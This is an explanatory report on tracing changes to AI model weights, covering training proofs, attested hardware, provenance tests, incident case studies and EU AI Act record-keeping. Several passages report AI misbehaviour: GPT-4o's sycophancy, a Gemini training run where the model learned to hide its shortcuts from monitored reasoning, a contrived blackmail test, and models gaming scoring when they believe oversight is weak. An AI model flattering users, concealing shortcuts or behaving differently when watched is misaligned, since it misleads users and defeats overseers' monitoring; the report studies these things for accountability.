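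These proofs rely on random challenges that are much cheaper to check than the original calculation. Most of the work in a neural network consists of multiplying matrices. Suppose a developer claims that multiplying A, with the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by B, with the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), gives C, with the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The auditor picks a random vector, say (1, 10), and multiplies it by B and then by A:

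- B × (1, 10) = (65, 87)
- A × (65, 87) = (239, 543)
- C × (1, 10) = (239, 543)

The results match. If the developer had written 23 instead of 22, the last line would begin with 249. A false matrix could pass by luck, but this is extremely unlikely when the numbers are chosen from a huge range. For matrices with thousands of rows, the auditor does thousands of times less work than the developer.

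Modern systems use a more elaborate method called sumcheck, so the auditor doesn't need to see the matrices. The developer first commits to the weights and data by publishing a short fingerprint that prevents later changes. For functions that are hard to express as multiplication and addition, the developer takes values from a public table and proves that every value used appears in it.

Producing the proof takes much longer than checking it. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved single steps of adapter training on models with up to 13 billion parameters. For the slowest of these models, a step with one training example took 249 seconds to prove, plus 554 seconds for the commitments. Checking the proof took under four seconds. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) put the proving time at about a thousand times that of the training step.

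At that rate, proving A's run would be impractical. Two passes through 40,000 conversations make 80,000 training examples, and at 249 seconds each, the proofs would take one GPU about 231 days, not counting the commitments. Newer systems are faster. Xia and colleagues list one that needs 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four GPUs, but the size of its model is not reported.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a complete proof that should fail if the developer swaps in a forbidden example, skips or reorders an update, or changes a setting. The proof would still cover only the calculation as the developer set it up. The systems that Xia and colleagues measured also convert the model to whole-number arithmetic before the proof is made, so the auditor has to check that the proof refers to the weights that customers use.

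An alternative that takes less computation is to prove only how a checkpoint performs, not how the developer made it. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses test text, and the developer proves the model's score on it. The developer cannot train for the test because the weights are fixed before the text is known. A regulator could use this method to check how much probability the pharmacy's secret model assigns to the correct children's doses.

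Liang and colleagues estimate the proving time at 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens. They added up separate timings for the main operations rather than timing a complete proof. The proving time doesn't depend on the length of the training run, and one commitment can serve many audits. A good score doesn't confirm the training record, though, since many different datasets could have produced that score.

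### Training in trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area whose memory the machine's owner cannot read or change. The chip measures the software loaded there and signs an attestation of what it measured. A developer who trains a model in such an area gets an attestation that is harder to falsify than one from an ordinary computer.

*Laminator* (2024) used this approach to make the claims in model cards verifiable. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, extended it to large language models, with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU that both support protected computing. For the pharmacy's run, it would work roughly as follows:

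1. The chip measures the training software before it starts.
2. The software hashes the base model and each conversation as it enters protected memory, so a later change to the file on disk makes no difference.
3. The GPU supplies its own signed statement that it is genuine and in protected mode.
4. After training, the software hashes the new weights.
5. The processor's attestation service signs a statement that covers all of these measurements.

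Training software usually reads its data in random order, which would change an ordinary hash of the whole dataset. Chantasantitam and colleagues instead turn each record into a large number and multiply the numbers together. The product is the same in any order, just as 2 × 3 × 5 equals 5 × 2 × 3, but replacing a record changes it. This takes about 2.4 milliseconds per record, or a little over three minutes for A's 80,000 readings.

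These measurements added between 0.1% and 2.3% to the time needed to fine-tune three models with up to 8 billion parameters. The runs with and without them all used protected hardware, so the figures exclude any slowdown from the protection itself. Asad and Grunseid (2026), who both work for Confidential.ai, measured that slowdown on one machine with eight GPUs in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Training slowed by 13% for a model with 41 billion parameters and 11% for one with about 43 billion. With 8-bit arithmetic, the slowdown for the smaller model was 24%. Nearly all the extra time was spent encrypting traffic between GPUs. They did not measure the time needed for attestation.

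| Method | Largest model tested | Extra cost | What the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random replay (Liu and Sharma) | 2.02 billion parameters | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | The recording program on the developer's machine |
| Zero-knowledge proof (Liao and colleagues) | 13 billion, for one adapter step on one example | About 1,000 times the step's own time | The cryptography |
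| Attested fine-tuning (Chantasantitam and colleagues) | 8 billion | 0.1% to 2.3%, on top of the cost of protected hardware | The chip makers, and that nobody tampers with the chips |
| Training in protected hardware, without measuring attestation (Asad and Grunseid) | About 43 billion | 11% to 13%, or 24% with 8-bit arithmetic | The same |

Trusted hardware is the only one of these methods that looks affordable for models of this size today. Its main weakness is physical access. Chantasantitam and colleagues do not defend against someone who interferes with the chips or infers secrets from side effects such as timing, and a developer who owns the machines could easily do both. Renting the machines from a cloud company would help, because the developer would then need an accomplice at that company.

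Cesarano and Monperrus suggest using attestation only for the training step and checking every repeatable operation with ordinary hashes, because any attestation moves trust to whoever attests. The pharmacy would then need protected hardware only for A.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes another option for developers without protected GPUs. They fine-tune at full speed on ordinary chips while saving cryptographic commitments, which a protected area of a normal processor later checks. This is essentially the replay method with a more trustworthy checker.

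Developers have to set up all of these methods before training starts, and there is little sign that many do. Casper and colleagues found no mention of techniques for tracing a model's provenance in the technical reports of the ten most downloaded open-weight model families released in 2025. They expect proofs of training to be useful for safety only in niche cases, at best. Medicine might well be one, but for most models investigators will have to work without a proof of training.

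### Testing two sets of weights for a shared origin

An investigator who has the weights of two models can test whether they were trained from the same initial weights, using methods from *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025). One test relies on the arbitrary order of the thousands of units in each layer. If two models were trained separately, unit 500 in one has no special connection with unit 500 in the other, but fine-tuning a model usually leaves its units where they were.

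The test has four steps:

1. For each unit in a layer of the first model, a program finds the unit with the most similar weights in the same layer of the second.
2. It calculates the rank correlation between the positions of the matched units. The correlation is close to 1 if the order is the same and close to 0 if the matches are random.
3. It converts the correlation into a p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if the models were independent.
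4. It combines the p-values of all the layers with Fisher's method, X = −2 Σ ln p.

The last step can combine weak evidence from many layers into strong evidence. Suppose each of 32 layers has a p-value of 0.1, which is weak evidence alone. X is then −2 × 32 × ln 0.1, or about 147. For independent models, X would average 64, and the chance of it reaching 147 is about 2 in 100 million.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues compared 21 public models that share the Llama-7B architecture and whose developers had documented their origins. Among the 210 possible pairs, the tests correctly identified every related pair. The investigator sets the rate of false alarms by choosing a threshold. At a threshold of 1%, about 1% of independent pairs will look related.

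Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can shuffle the units and adjust the connections between them, which defeats the simple test without changing any of the model's answers. A second version of the test matches the units twice, using signals from two different matrices in the same layer. If the models are related, both matchings should pair the same units, even after shuffling. This version also works across some differences in architecture, and it identified which parts of Llama 3.1 8B Meta had reused in the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. Its p-values are no longer exact, but they behaved as expected in the experiments.

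A developer can also plant a watermark, a deliberate pattern in the model's weights or output that identifies the model later. Casper and colleagues report that watermarks meant to identify a model's output can become undetectable after quantisation, fine-tuning, merging or pruning, which are the changes an investigator is trying to trace.

### Testing through queries alone

Companies that sell online access to a model rarely share its weights. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to test whether a model descends from another without access to its weights. Unlike the tests for a changed service described earlier, this one works even after fine-tuning has altered the model's answers.

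Like the proof of training data, the method relies on models gradually forgetting their training text. A model assigns slightly higher probability to text from late in its original training than to text from early on, and some of this difference survives fine-tuning by another company. The original developer measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each text in a sample of the training data, then calculates the rank correlation between these probabilities and the order of training. If the developer shuffled the texts at random before training, an unrelated model's probabilities would correlate with that order only by chance.

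The correlation can be convincing even if it is tiny. With 100,000 texts, chance typically produces correlations of about 0.003 in either direction. A correlation of 0.02, more than six times that size, would occur by chance less than once in a billion tests.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tried this on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the public models Pythia and OLMo, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The p-value was at most about 1 in 100 million in all but six cases. They also tested text without access to the model that wrote it. One method could work with a few hundred tokens, but the original developer had to repeat the last part of training with the data in different orders and see which version the text resembled most. A method without retraining needed several hundred thousand tokens.

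The query test needs the probabilities the model assigns to given texts, which many online services don't return. It also needs the original order of the training data, which gives developers another good reason to save that order.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

An investigator may not have a particular parent in mind. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2025), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, reconstructed whole family trees from the weights. They first measured the distances between models, since a child's weights are usually close to its parent's. Suppose three models have these distances:

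| Pair | Distance |
|---|---|
| X and Y | 2 |
| Y and Z | 3 |
| X and Z | 5 |

Linking X to Y and Y to Z connects all three models with the shortest total length, 5. This suggests that Y is in the middle, but any of the three could still be the founder. To find the direction of each link, Horwitz and colleagues used the number of unusually large weights, which tends to change steadily in one direction as training continues. If this number indicates that X came before Y and Y before Z, then X is the founder, Y its child and Z its grandchild.

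Such methods are needed because documentation on Hugging Face is poor. The survey cited by Bin Adil and Aamir found that more than 60% of models there had no documented parent. If that share still held in July 2026, about 1.7 million of the 2.9 million repositories would have none. Some of these are original models, which have no parent, but developers train few models from scratch.

The descriptions that do exist can also mislead. Laufer and colleagues found that two models with the same parent tended to have more similar descriptions than a parent and child did, so an investigator who guessed at parentage from descriptions could easily mistake a sibling for a parent. They also found that licences tended to become more permissive from parent to child, often in breach of the parent's terms, so a model's stated licence is weak evidence of its parentage.

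Recovering the full tree by comparing every pair among 2.9 million models would take about 4.2 trillion comparisons, although a program could skip most pairs because their architectures don't match. Testing one model against 1.7 million others at the 1% level would also produce about 17,000 false matches. A threshold of 1 in 100 million reduces the expected number to 0.017, so a search this large needs p-values as small as those in these studies.

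Casper and colleagues list further gaps. Most methods for recovering a model's family tree assume a single parent, so they fail on merged models like the pharmacy's B. Distillation leaves no copied weights to compare, and a determined developer can disguise a model's origin.

### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

A public dispute in July 2025 showed how hard such evidence can be to interpret. Huawei had just released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter model that it presented as its own work, trained on its own Ascend chips. A group calling itself HonestAGI then published an analysis on GitHub claiming that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B instead of training it from scratch.

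HonestAGI measured how widely the weights vary in each layer's attention matrices, which relate words to one another. The measurements form a curve from the first layer to the last. The curves for Pangu and Qwen had a correlation of 0.927, which the group considered far too high for a coincidence.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which developed Pangu, denied the claim. It said the model was not made by further training another company's model and had important innovations of its own. It acknowledged using some open-source code and said it had followed the licences. Someone replying on GitHub in the name of the Pangu team called the method unscientific and reported that other pairs of models also had high correlations, including 0.87 for Baichuan2-13B and Qwen1.5-14B. An anonymous writer who claimed to work on Pangu then accused the team of copying other companies' models, but offered no way to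 confirm this.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because two curves that both rise from layer to layer will correlate strongly even if they are unrelated. For example, the sequences 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 have a correlation of 0.99. HonestAGI would have needed to show how often independently trained models reach 0.927, and the comparisons in the GitHub reply suggest that high values are not rare. This doesn't clear Huawei, since 0.927 is still higher than 0.87, and a model expanded from another and trained further could show the same pattern.

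Both sides could have offered better evidence. The accusers could have matched individual units, as in the independence tests, which gives a much clearer idea of how much similarity to expect by chance. Huawei could have shown an independent auditor its early checkpoints and data order. If the model had started from random weights, replaying a few stretches from the beginning of training would have been far more convincing than a denial.

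### From probable descent to an explanation

Suppose a rival chain's assistant also gives the wrong dose of the children's painkiller. Its weights are public, and a test of whether they are independent of checkpoint A gives a p-value of 1 in 100 million. The rival may have copied A, but the two models would also fail the test if both companies had started from the same public base model and never seen each other's work.

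The investigator therefore has to compare both models with the base as well. If the rival's model shares changes with A that the base lacks, it is more likely to descend from A, although similar training data could explain some of the overlap. Li and colleagues' comparison test can then suggest which model came first, but it makes enough mistakes that a court would want other evidence.

Even certainty that the rival's model descends from A would not explain the wrong dose. The model may have inherited the mistake from A, or the rival may have introduced it by training on its own conversations. The tests can't show which conversations those were, whether the rival licensed A or stole it, why its engineers changed the model, or who approved the result. The investigator needs the rival's records to learn these things. If those records name a different parent, the test result gives a regulator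 good reason to demand the training data and the original checkpoints.

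## Tracing a behaviour to the change that caused it

A company that has kept its checkpoints and its log can trace a fault to the change that caused it. An investigator finds the first version with the fault, checks the log for what changed, and retrains without the suspected change to see whether the fault disappears. Companies often publish an explanation without reporting the result of retraining, as OpenAI did in two of the four cases below.

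### The procedure

Suppose that by autumn the pharmacy chain has fine-tuned its assistant 32 times since a version that staff tested thoroughly, and has kept every checkpoint. The latest one sometimes tells customers with a sore throat to use up antibiotics left over from an earlier illness. The investigation has five steps:

1. Turn the complaint into a measurement. The investigator writes 30 questions about sore throats, asks each one ten times, and counts the answers that recommend leftover antibiotics. If the fault occurs in 2% of answers, 300 answers will miss it only 0.2% of the time, while 50 answers would miss it 36% of the time.
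2. Reproduce the fault on the latest checkpoint, with the system prompt, decoding settings and serving software from the log. If it doesn't appear, the cause may lie outside the weights, as in Anthropic's serving faults of 2025.
3. Ask earlier checkpoints the same questions, with the same prompt and settings, and find the first one with the fault.
4. Compare the training record of that checkpoint with the record of the one before it.
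5. Retrain without the suspected change and measure again.

In step 3 she needs to test only five of the 32 checkpoints if the fault appeared once and stayed, because each test halves the number of candidates and 2⁵ = 32.

| Test | Checkpoint | Fault present? | First faulty checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | No | 17 to 32 |
| 2 | 24 | Yes | 17 to 24 |
| 3 | 20 | No | 21 to 24 |
| 4 | 22 | No | 23 or 24 |
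| 5 | 23 | Yes | 23 |

The assumption fails if the fault comes and goes. Suppose checkpoints 5 to 9 also had the fault, and later training suppressed it, as 200 harmless examples suppressed emergent misalignment in OpenAI's experiments. The five tests would still identify checkpoint 23, and nobody would learn about the customers who received bad advice months earlier. A fault that rises gradually from 0.1% to 2% has no clear starting point, so the result depends on the threshold for counting it as present. After a merge, the investigator has to search the history of each parent model.

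Testing all 32 checkpoints would take 9,600 answers instead of 1,500. That is manageable for a pharmacy's assistant if a program can score the answers, and it works even if the fault comes and goes between checkpoints. Testing fewer checkpoints is more useful when pharmacists have to read every answer, or when there are thousands of checkpoints.

Suppose the record for checkpoint 23 lists three changes: 900 conversations from a chain the company has just bought, a higher learning rate, and a new program for removing customers' names. The investigator retrains from checkpoint 22 in several ways, using three random seeds for each.

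| Retraining from checkpoint 22 | Faulty answers out of 300, by seed |
|---|---|
| With all three changes | 21, 18, 24 |
| Without the 900 conversations | 0, 0, 0 |
| With the old learning rate | 17, 20, 19 |
| With the old name-removal program | 22, 16, 20 |
| With only the 900 conversations added | 19, 17, 22 |

The first row is easy to skip, but reruns vary, so she has to confirm that the recipe produces the fault at all before she draws conclusions from its absence in other runs. The last row shows that the conversations are enough to cause the fault without the other two changes.

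### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage. On Monday they started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so an answer from that day could have come from either set of weights.

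OpenAI published two explanations for the model's sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed it to too much focus on short-term user feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) described a combination of changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial separately. One change added a reward signal for reinforcement learning, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

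The records OpenAI reports using are mostly test results: automated evaluations, a trial with a small number of users, comments from expert testers, and feedback after the launch. Some testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because the other results were good. OpenAI explains unusually clearly what the approvers had seen, but doesn't mention a change log, a search through intermediate checkpoints, or any retraining with one of the changes left out.

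Restoring the old version can show that the update caused the behaviour, but not which change in it was responsible. Three changes can be combined in 2³ = 8 ways. The old model had none of the changes and the update had all of them, so a full test would need six more models. With ten changes, it would need 1,022. OpenAI may already have had some of these models, because it tests many adjustments separately before combining them. If it kept those checkpoints, it could have measured sycophancy in each without new training.

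### OpenAI's goblins

A year later OpenAI investigated a much less serious fault and published more of the evidence. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%. This caused little alarm until GPT-5.4 made the habit much more obvious.

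The first lead came from production traffic. At the time, ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, a system prompt that asked for playful language. It accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Goblin mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent per response with Nerdy as without it, far too large a difference for a general internet trend to explain.

The prompt explained only part of the behaviour, so the investigators examined reinforcement learning. They used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to compare answers to the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward signal designed for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with creatures. Comparing answers to the same task rules out the subject as an explanation, but the goblin answers may also have been more playful in other ways. The investigators could easily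 have checked this by replacing "goblin" with a dull word and scoring the answers again, but OpenAI does not report such a test.

During training, mentions of goblins also became more common without the Nerdy prompt, by nearly the same proportion as with it. OpenAI suggests that some of the model's rewarded answers became examples for later fine-tuning, creating a feedback loop. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with a suspicious number of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

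OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality and still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI added an instruction against them to the prompt in Codex. With a record of which model wrote each saved answer, engineers could have found the affected examples without knowing which animals to look for.

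For this investigation, OpenAI used production responses sorted by personality, answers and scores saved during reinforcement learning, measurements from different points in training, and the later fine-tuning data. OpenAI mentions no approvals, hashes or general change log, and doesn't report retraining the same model without the Nerdy reward. Its conclusion is plausible because several independent kinds of evidence agree, though OpenAI says only that the evidence "suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training.

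### Google's misapplied penalty

Developers sometimes penalise a model during training for taking shortcuts, such as passing a test without doing the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which Google accidentally applied such a penalty to the model's written reasoning. This meant the model could avoid the penalty by not mentioning its shortcuts.

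*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of related terms, fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

An investigator who had only searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that the model was cheating much less. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 would be silent and 89 discussed. If the 26% rise applies to the number of shortcuts, there would be 126 at the end, with 46 silent and 80 discussed. The number discussed would have fallen by only about 10%, so much of the 61% fall in suspicious words would reflect the model using them less often. The choice of measurement in step 1 can therefore determine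 what the investigation concludes.

Google also had something close to a control, a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the model's reasoning. Discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop discussing them. Several repetitions would make the evidence stronger, because two runs can differ by chance. The runs may also have differed in other ways, since they are described only as "comparable".

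These figures come from reasoning and solutions saved throughout the run, and from the results of the comparison run. The quoted passage doesn't mention how engineers discovered the mistake, who had set the penalty, or whether they searched for other runs with the same setting. The run was small and not part of any production model.

### The Grok incidents

xAI's chatbot Grok answers users' posts on the social network X. In May 2025 it began to bring up alleged violence against white people in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The company's statement, quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic.

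xAI thus had a record of what changed and when, but it did not publicly answer the question of who. According to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025), it acknowledged that the change had bypassed its review process and did not disclose who was responsible. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* adds that xAI did not explain how someone had obtained such access or why nobody had noticed at first. Something similar had happened in February. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) recalls that xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin had then blamed an employee for an unapproved prompt change, which briefly made Grok censor sources critical of Elon Musk and Donald Trump.

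Grok also questioned the historical consensus on the number of people killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI did not clarify whether the May change was responsible. The company could have tested this in minutes by asking Grok the same question many times with each version of the prompt.

In July Grok posted antisemitic and other racist messages, and xAI reversed recent changes to its prompt. In a statement on 12 July, the company attributed the behaviour to an update in the code that prepares Grok's input. For 16 hours this code had added outdated instructions. xAI said the underlying language model was not involved, and its staff had found the lines responsible by removing instructions and testing the results. It did not publish those results or say who had approved the update.

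After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub. That makes prompt changes easier to see, but instructions added by other code may not appear in the published file, so an outsider comparing two versions could blame the wrong change. The log should therefore include the complete text that the model received. It should also include the root hash of the weights before and after the change, because otherwise outsiders must trust xAI's claim that the model stayed the same.

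### Data attribution and model comparison

Staff can remove a line from a prompt in seconds, but removing data from a model requires retraining it. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to narrow down the possible causes before retraining.

Data attribution is an attempt to identify the training examples that caused a behaviour. Most methods estimate how the behaviour would change if the developer left out a few examples. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* points out that this is useful when a few examples are responsible, but misleading when any large enough group of examples would produce the behaviour. Suppose 50 of the pharmacy's conversations recommend leftover antibiotics, and any 20 of them are enough to teach the model the habit. Removing one leaves 49, which is still enough, so each conversation would get a score of zero even though together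 they cause the habit.

Google DeepMind's researchers found a similar problem when they removed whole groups of examples. Gemini 3 Flash sometimes disputes that the year is 2026. The researchers trained its base version on 10,000 prompts from the training set of Olmo 3, an open model that doesn't do this. They used either the original answers or new ones written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. For 734 of the prompts, at least one of the two answers mentioned a date.

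| Answers to the 734 date prompts | Answers to the other prompts | Did the model doubt the date? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Yes |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | No |
| None (prompts removed) | Gemini's | Yes |
| None (prompts removed) | Olmo's | No |

An investigator who only removed the 734 prompts from the Gemini data would have wrongly concluded that they didn't cause the habit. Replacing their answers got rid of it. The researchers suspect that when they remove the clearest examples, related behaviour in the remaining answers produces the habit instead, but they don't know exactly how. This complicates step 5 of the procedure. If the antibiotics fault had survived the removal of the 900 conversations, the investigator should next have kept the customers' questions and replaced the answers with ones written by pharmacists.

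The method won't always lead to a single group of examples. The same researchers studied a contrived test in which a model can blackmail someone. Almost every group of Gemini's answers they added to the Olmo data increased the rate of blackmail, even one that made up less than 1% of the examples. These results are preliminary, and Olmo may have refrained from blackmail partly because it was not capable enough to recognise the opportunity.

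Comparing checkpoints from different stages of training can show which records to read first. In Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, researchers took two Gemini models after their original training and gave them only supervised fine-tuning, which uses examples of good answers. On a range of safety tests, these versions behaved much like the production models, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. It therefore makes sense to start with the fine-tuning examples when tracing a fault in Gemini. The researchers don't extend this finding to other model families, and OpenAI traced the goblins to a reward. But any developer who keeps a checkpoint from the end of each stage can make the same comparison.

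An investigator who has two checkpoints and no training data can still learn something about the data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares the models' activations, the intermediate numbers they calculate while reading a text. The procedure is simple:

1. Give both models the same random text.
2. Subtract the first model's activations from the second's on the first few tokens.
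3. Add the difference to the model's activations while it writes.

The resulting text resembles the material used in fine-tuning. If a supplier refused to describe its training data, a regulator with the weights from before and after fine-tuning could use this text to get an idea of what the data was about. The result applies to fine-tuning on one narrow subject, and a routine update that mixes dozens of subjects would probably be harder to interpret. Even a clear trace would not identify which examples caused a particular fault.

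Other experiments vary the model's situation instead of its training. *Why do models task game* investigates why models exploit flaws in how a task is scored. For DeepSeek v4 Pro, the causes included what the model believed about oversight, how capable it thought the grader was, and whether partial success earned points. Such experiments can't identify the training change responsible, but they can improve the measurement in step 1. If the investigator's questions make a model think someone is watching closely, the fault may disappear during the test and return in normal use.

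### Sequence and cause

A log records the order of events, so a harmless change can appear to have caused a problem that came after it. Suppose the pharmacy deploys checkpoint 23 in early November, and complaints about antibiotics then rise from 10 a week to 20. Winter has also begun, and questions about antibiotics have risen from 500 a week to 1,000, so the complaint rate is still 2%. If the investigator gives the November questions to checkpoint 22 and finds the same rate of bad answers as with checkpoint 23, the new weights did not cause the rise in complaints.

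Such an experiment still depends on the log, which identifies the two checkpoints, the prompt and the settings to use. The log also limits how many experiments she needs, because without it she would have to consider every change the company might have made since the last good version.

With the two checkpoints alone, the investigator can establish that the fault first appeared in checkpoint 23. To attribute it to the 900 conversations, she also needs those conversations, the training code and enough computing power to repeat the training run several times. A pharmacy could provide all this for a small fine-tuned model. For a model like GPT-4o, a regulator would probably have to ask the developer to do the retraining and let an outside expert check the settings and results. If nobody is willing to pay for that, the investigator should report the conversations as the most likely cause and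 list the changes she could not rule out.

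## What AI law requires developers to record

The law may not have required a developer to keep the training records an investigator asks for. The most detailed record-keeping duties are in the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which has one set of rules for AI systems with sensitive uses and another for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. So far, only the record-keeping duties for general-purpose models apply. US state laws mostly require public notices and incident reports. From 9 December 2026, a European directive on product liability gives companies a financial reason to keep good records, because a court can hold it against them if they withhold evidence.

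### Logs and documentation for high-risk systems

The AI Act classes a system as high-risk if it has a listed use, such as sorting job applications or assessing people's credit, or if it falls under certain product regulations, such as those for medical devices. The pharmacy's assistant would probably be in neither group while it answers general questions, but it might count as a medical device if it calculated doses for individual patients.

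Four articles set out what the provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, has to record:

- Article 11 requires technical documentation, which the provider must keep up to date. It covers changes over the system's lifetime, any pre-trained models from other companies and how the provider modified them, and test reports with a date and signature.
- The European Union's *Article 12 Record-keeping* (2024) requires the system to log events automatically, including those that help to identify a "substantial modification".
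- The European Union's *Article 18 Documentation keeping* (2024) requires the provider to keep the documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. This includes papers on changes approved by notified bodies, the outside organisations that assess some products.
- Article 19 requires the provider to keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period.

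Providers must keep documentation for ten years but can keep logs for as little as six months. If a customer complained in November about an answer from 27 March, an investigator could read the signed test reports for every documented version, but the provider might already have deleted the log showing which version was live. Article 12 also doesn't list the entries a log must have, so a provider could comply without ever recording a root hash.

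A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. A provider that described its monthly fine-tuning in advance can therefore continue it without a new assessment, but must still update the documentation.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. It also simplified the documentation for smaller companies.

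### The Model Documentation Form

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ operations and can generate language, images or video. Above 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", which brings further duties. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026, but models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

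Most large developers intend to comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign have to show another way that they comply with the law.

The Code comes with a template, the *Model Documentation Form*. Four of its fields could help someone trace a change to the weights.

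| Field | What the developer enters | Weakness for an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Model authenticity | A secure hash, for example, or the web address of an online service, "where available" | The address can stay the same when the weights behind it change |
| Model dependencies | Names and versions of the general-purpose models that the developer modified | No hashes, merge proportions or order of operations |
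| How data was obtained and selected | Methods and sources, including models that generated synthetic data | Covers the teachers in distillation, but not their hashes |
| Decision rationale | How and why the developer made its main training choices, in about 200 words | No names of the people who approved them |

The authenticity field is the most promising, but a developer that sells only online access can fill it in with a web address. The form also reserves this field for regulators. A company that builds a product on the model is entitled to see the model's dependencies but not any hash in the authenticity field, so it needs a signature or some other source to check that it received the right files.

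The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) requires developers to update a model's documentation when the information in it changes, including for new versions of the same model. They must keep the old documentation for ten years after the model's release. If a developer releases a model in March 2026 and updates it in June, an investigator should still be able to compare the March and June documents in early 2036.

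However, she may have nothing to compare the March hash with, because the chapter covers documents, not checkpoints. The developer could delete the March weights in June and still comply. The chapter also requires protection only from "unintended" alterations. Ordinary access controls and backups would probably meet that requirement, but they would not expose a manager who deliberately rewrote the document.

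Developers of free and open-source models can be exempt from this documentation altogether, unless the model poses systemic risk. The exemption covers many of the models that other people fine-tune and merge. The Commission reasons that these models are already transparent because they are open, but releasing a model's weights reveals much less about their history than about the weights themselves.

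### Model Reports and incident reports

For models with systemic risk, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) requires a Model Report before release. The report describes the versions on the market, the test results, the reasons for accepting the remaining risks, and how the company decided to go ahead. It comes closer to the approval records that investigators need than anything in the form.

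The developer must update the report when something materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risks, for instance when further training materially changes what the model can do or tends to do. If the change is deliberate, the update must be complete before customers get the new version. The developer must also send the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, an update on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

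Each update to the report includes a changelog with a version number, a date, and an explanation of how and why the report changed. This changelog does not necessarily record every change to the weights. A developer may not have to add an entry after twenty rounds of fine-tuning if it considers them minor, and a serious incident can require a new entry even if the weights stayed the same. OpenAI's staff could sincerely have judged the sycophantic update to GPT-4o minor because their tests had looked good, though that update came before the Code.

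The duty to report serious incidents is in the AI Act itself. The Code adds deadlines, which run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

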